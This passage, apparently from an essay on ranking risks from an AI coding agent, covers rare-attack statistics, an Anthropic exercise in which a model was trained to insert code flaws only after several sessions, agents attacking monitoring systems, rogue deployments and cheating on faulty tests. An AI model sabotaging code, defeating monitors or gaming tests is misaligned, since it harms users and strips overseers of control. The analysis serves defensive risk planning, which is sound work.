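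A clean record provides less reassurance about rare attacks than it seems to. If an event never happens in n independent runs, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 tasks without an attack on the monitoring system, the company couldn't rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which is 50 times the estimate in the table. It would need about 150,000 tasks without an attack to support that estimate, assuming it would have noticed one. The record would be even weaker evidence if the agent were waiting for wider access before attacking.

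Testing doesn't fully solve this problem. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to introduce flaws into code only after it had worked several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the model, but its routine monitoring detected the harmful behaviour. Anthropic also says that much of the harm from sabotaged research could come from a few rare opportunities, which an audit may never reproduce.

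A large enough damage figure can justify any expense, and the 1,000 in the table is a guess. If the true figure were 100, the monitoring system would account for only 2 units of expected damage, less than any other target, and the company would be wrong to spend most of its budget there.

This is a good argument against expensive protection based on speculative numbers, but a weaker argument against simple limits on access. Anthropic, for instance, used Mythos Preview widely as an autonomous agent without letting it manage access controls. The dental software company could easily do the same, since fixing bugs in a booking system doesn't require changing who can see what. Such a limit also protects against an agent that has no standing goal but damages a security system while trying to finish its work.

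The estimates will also go out of date. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months as agents improved. A better model may cheat less often on faulty tests but still be more likely to defeat the monitoring system. The company should therefore redo its ranking whenever it changes the model or widens the agent's permissions.
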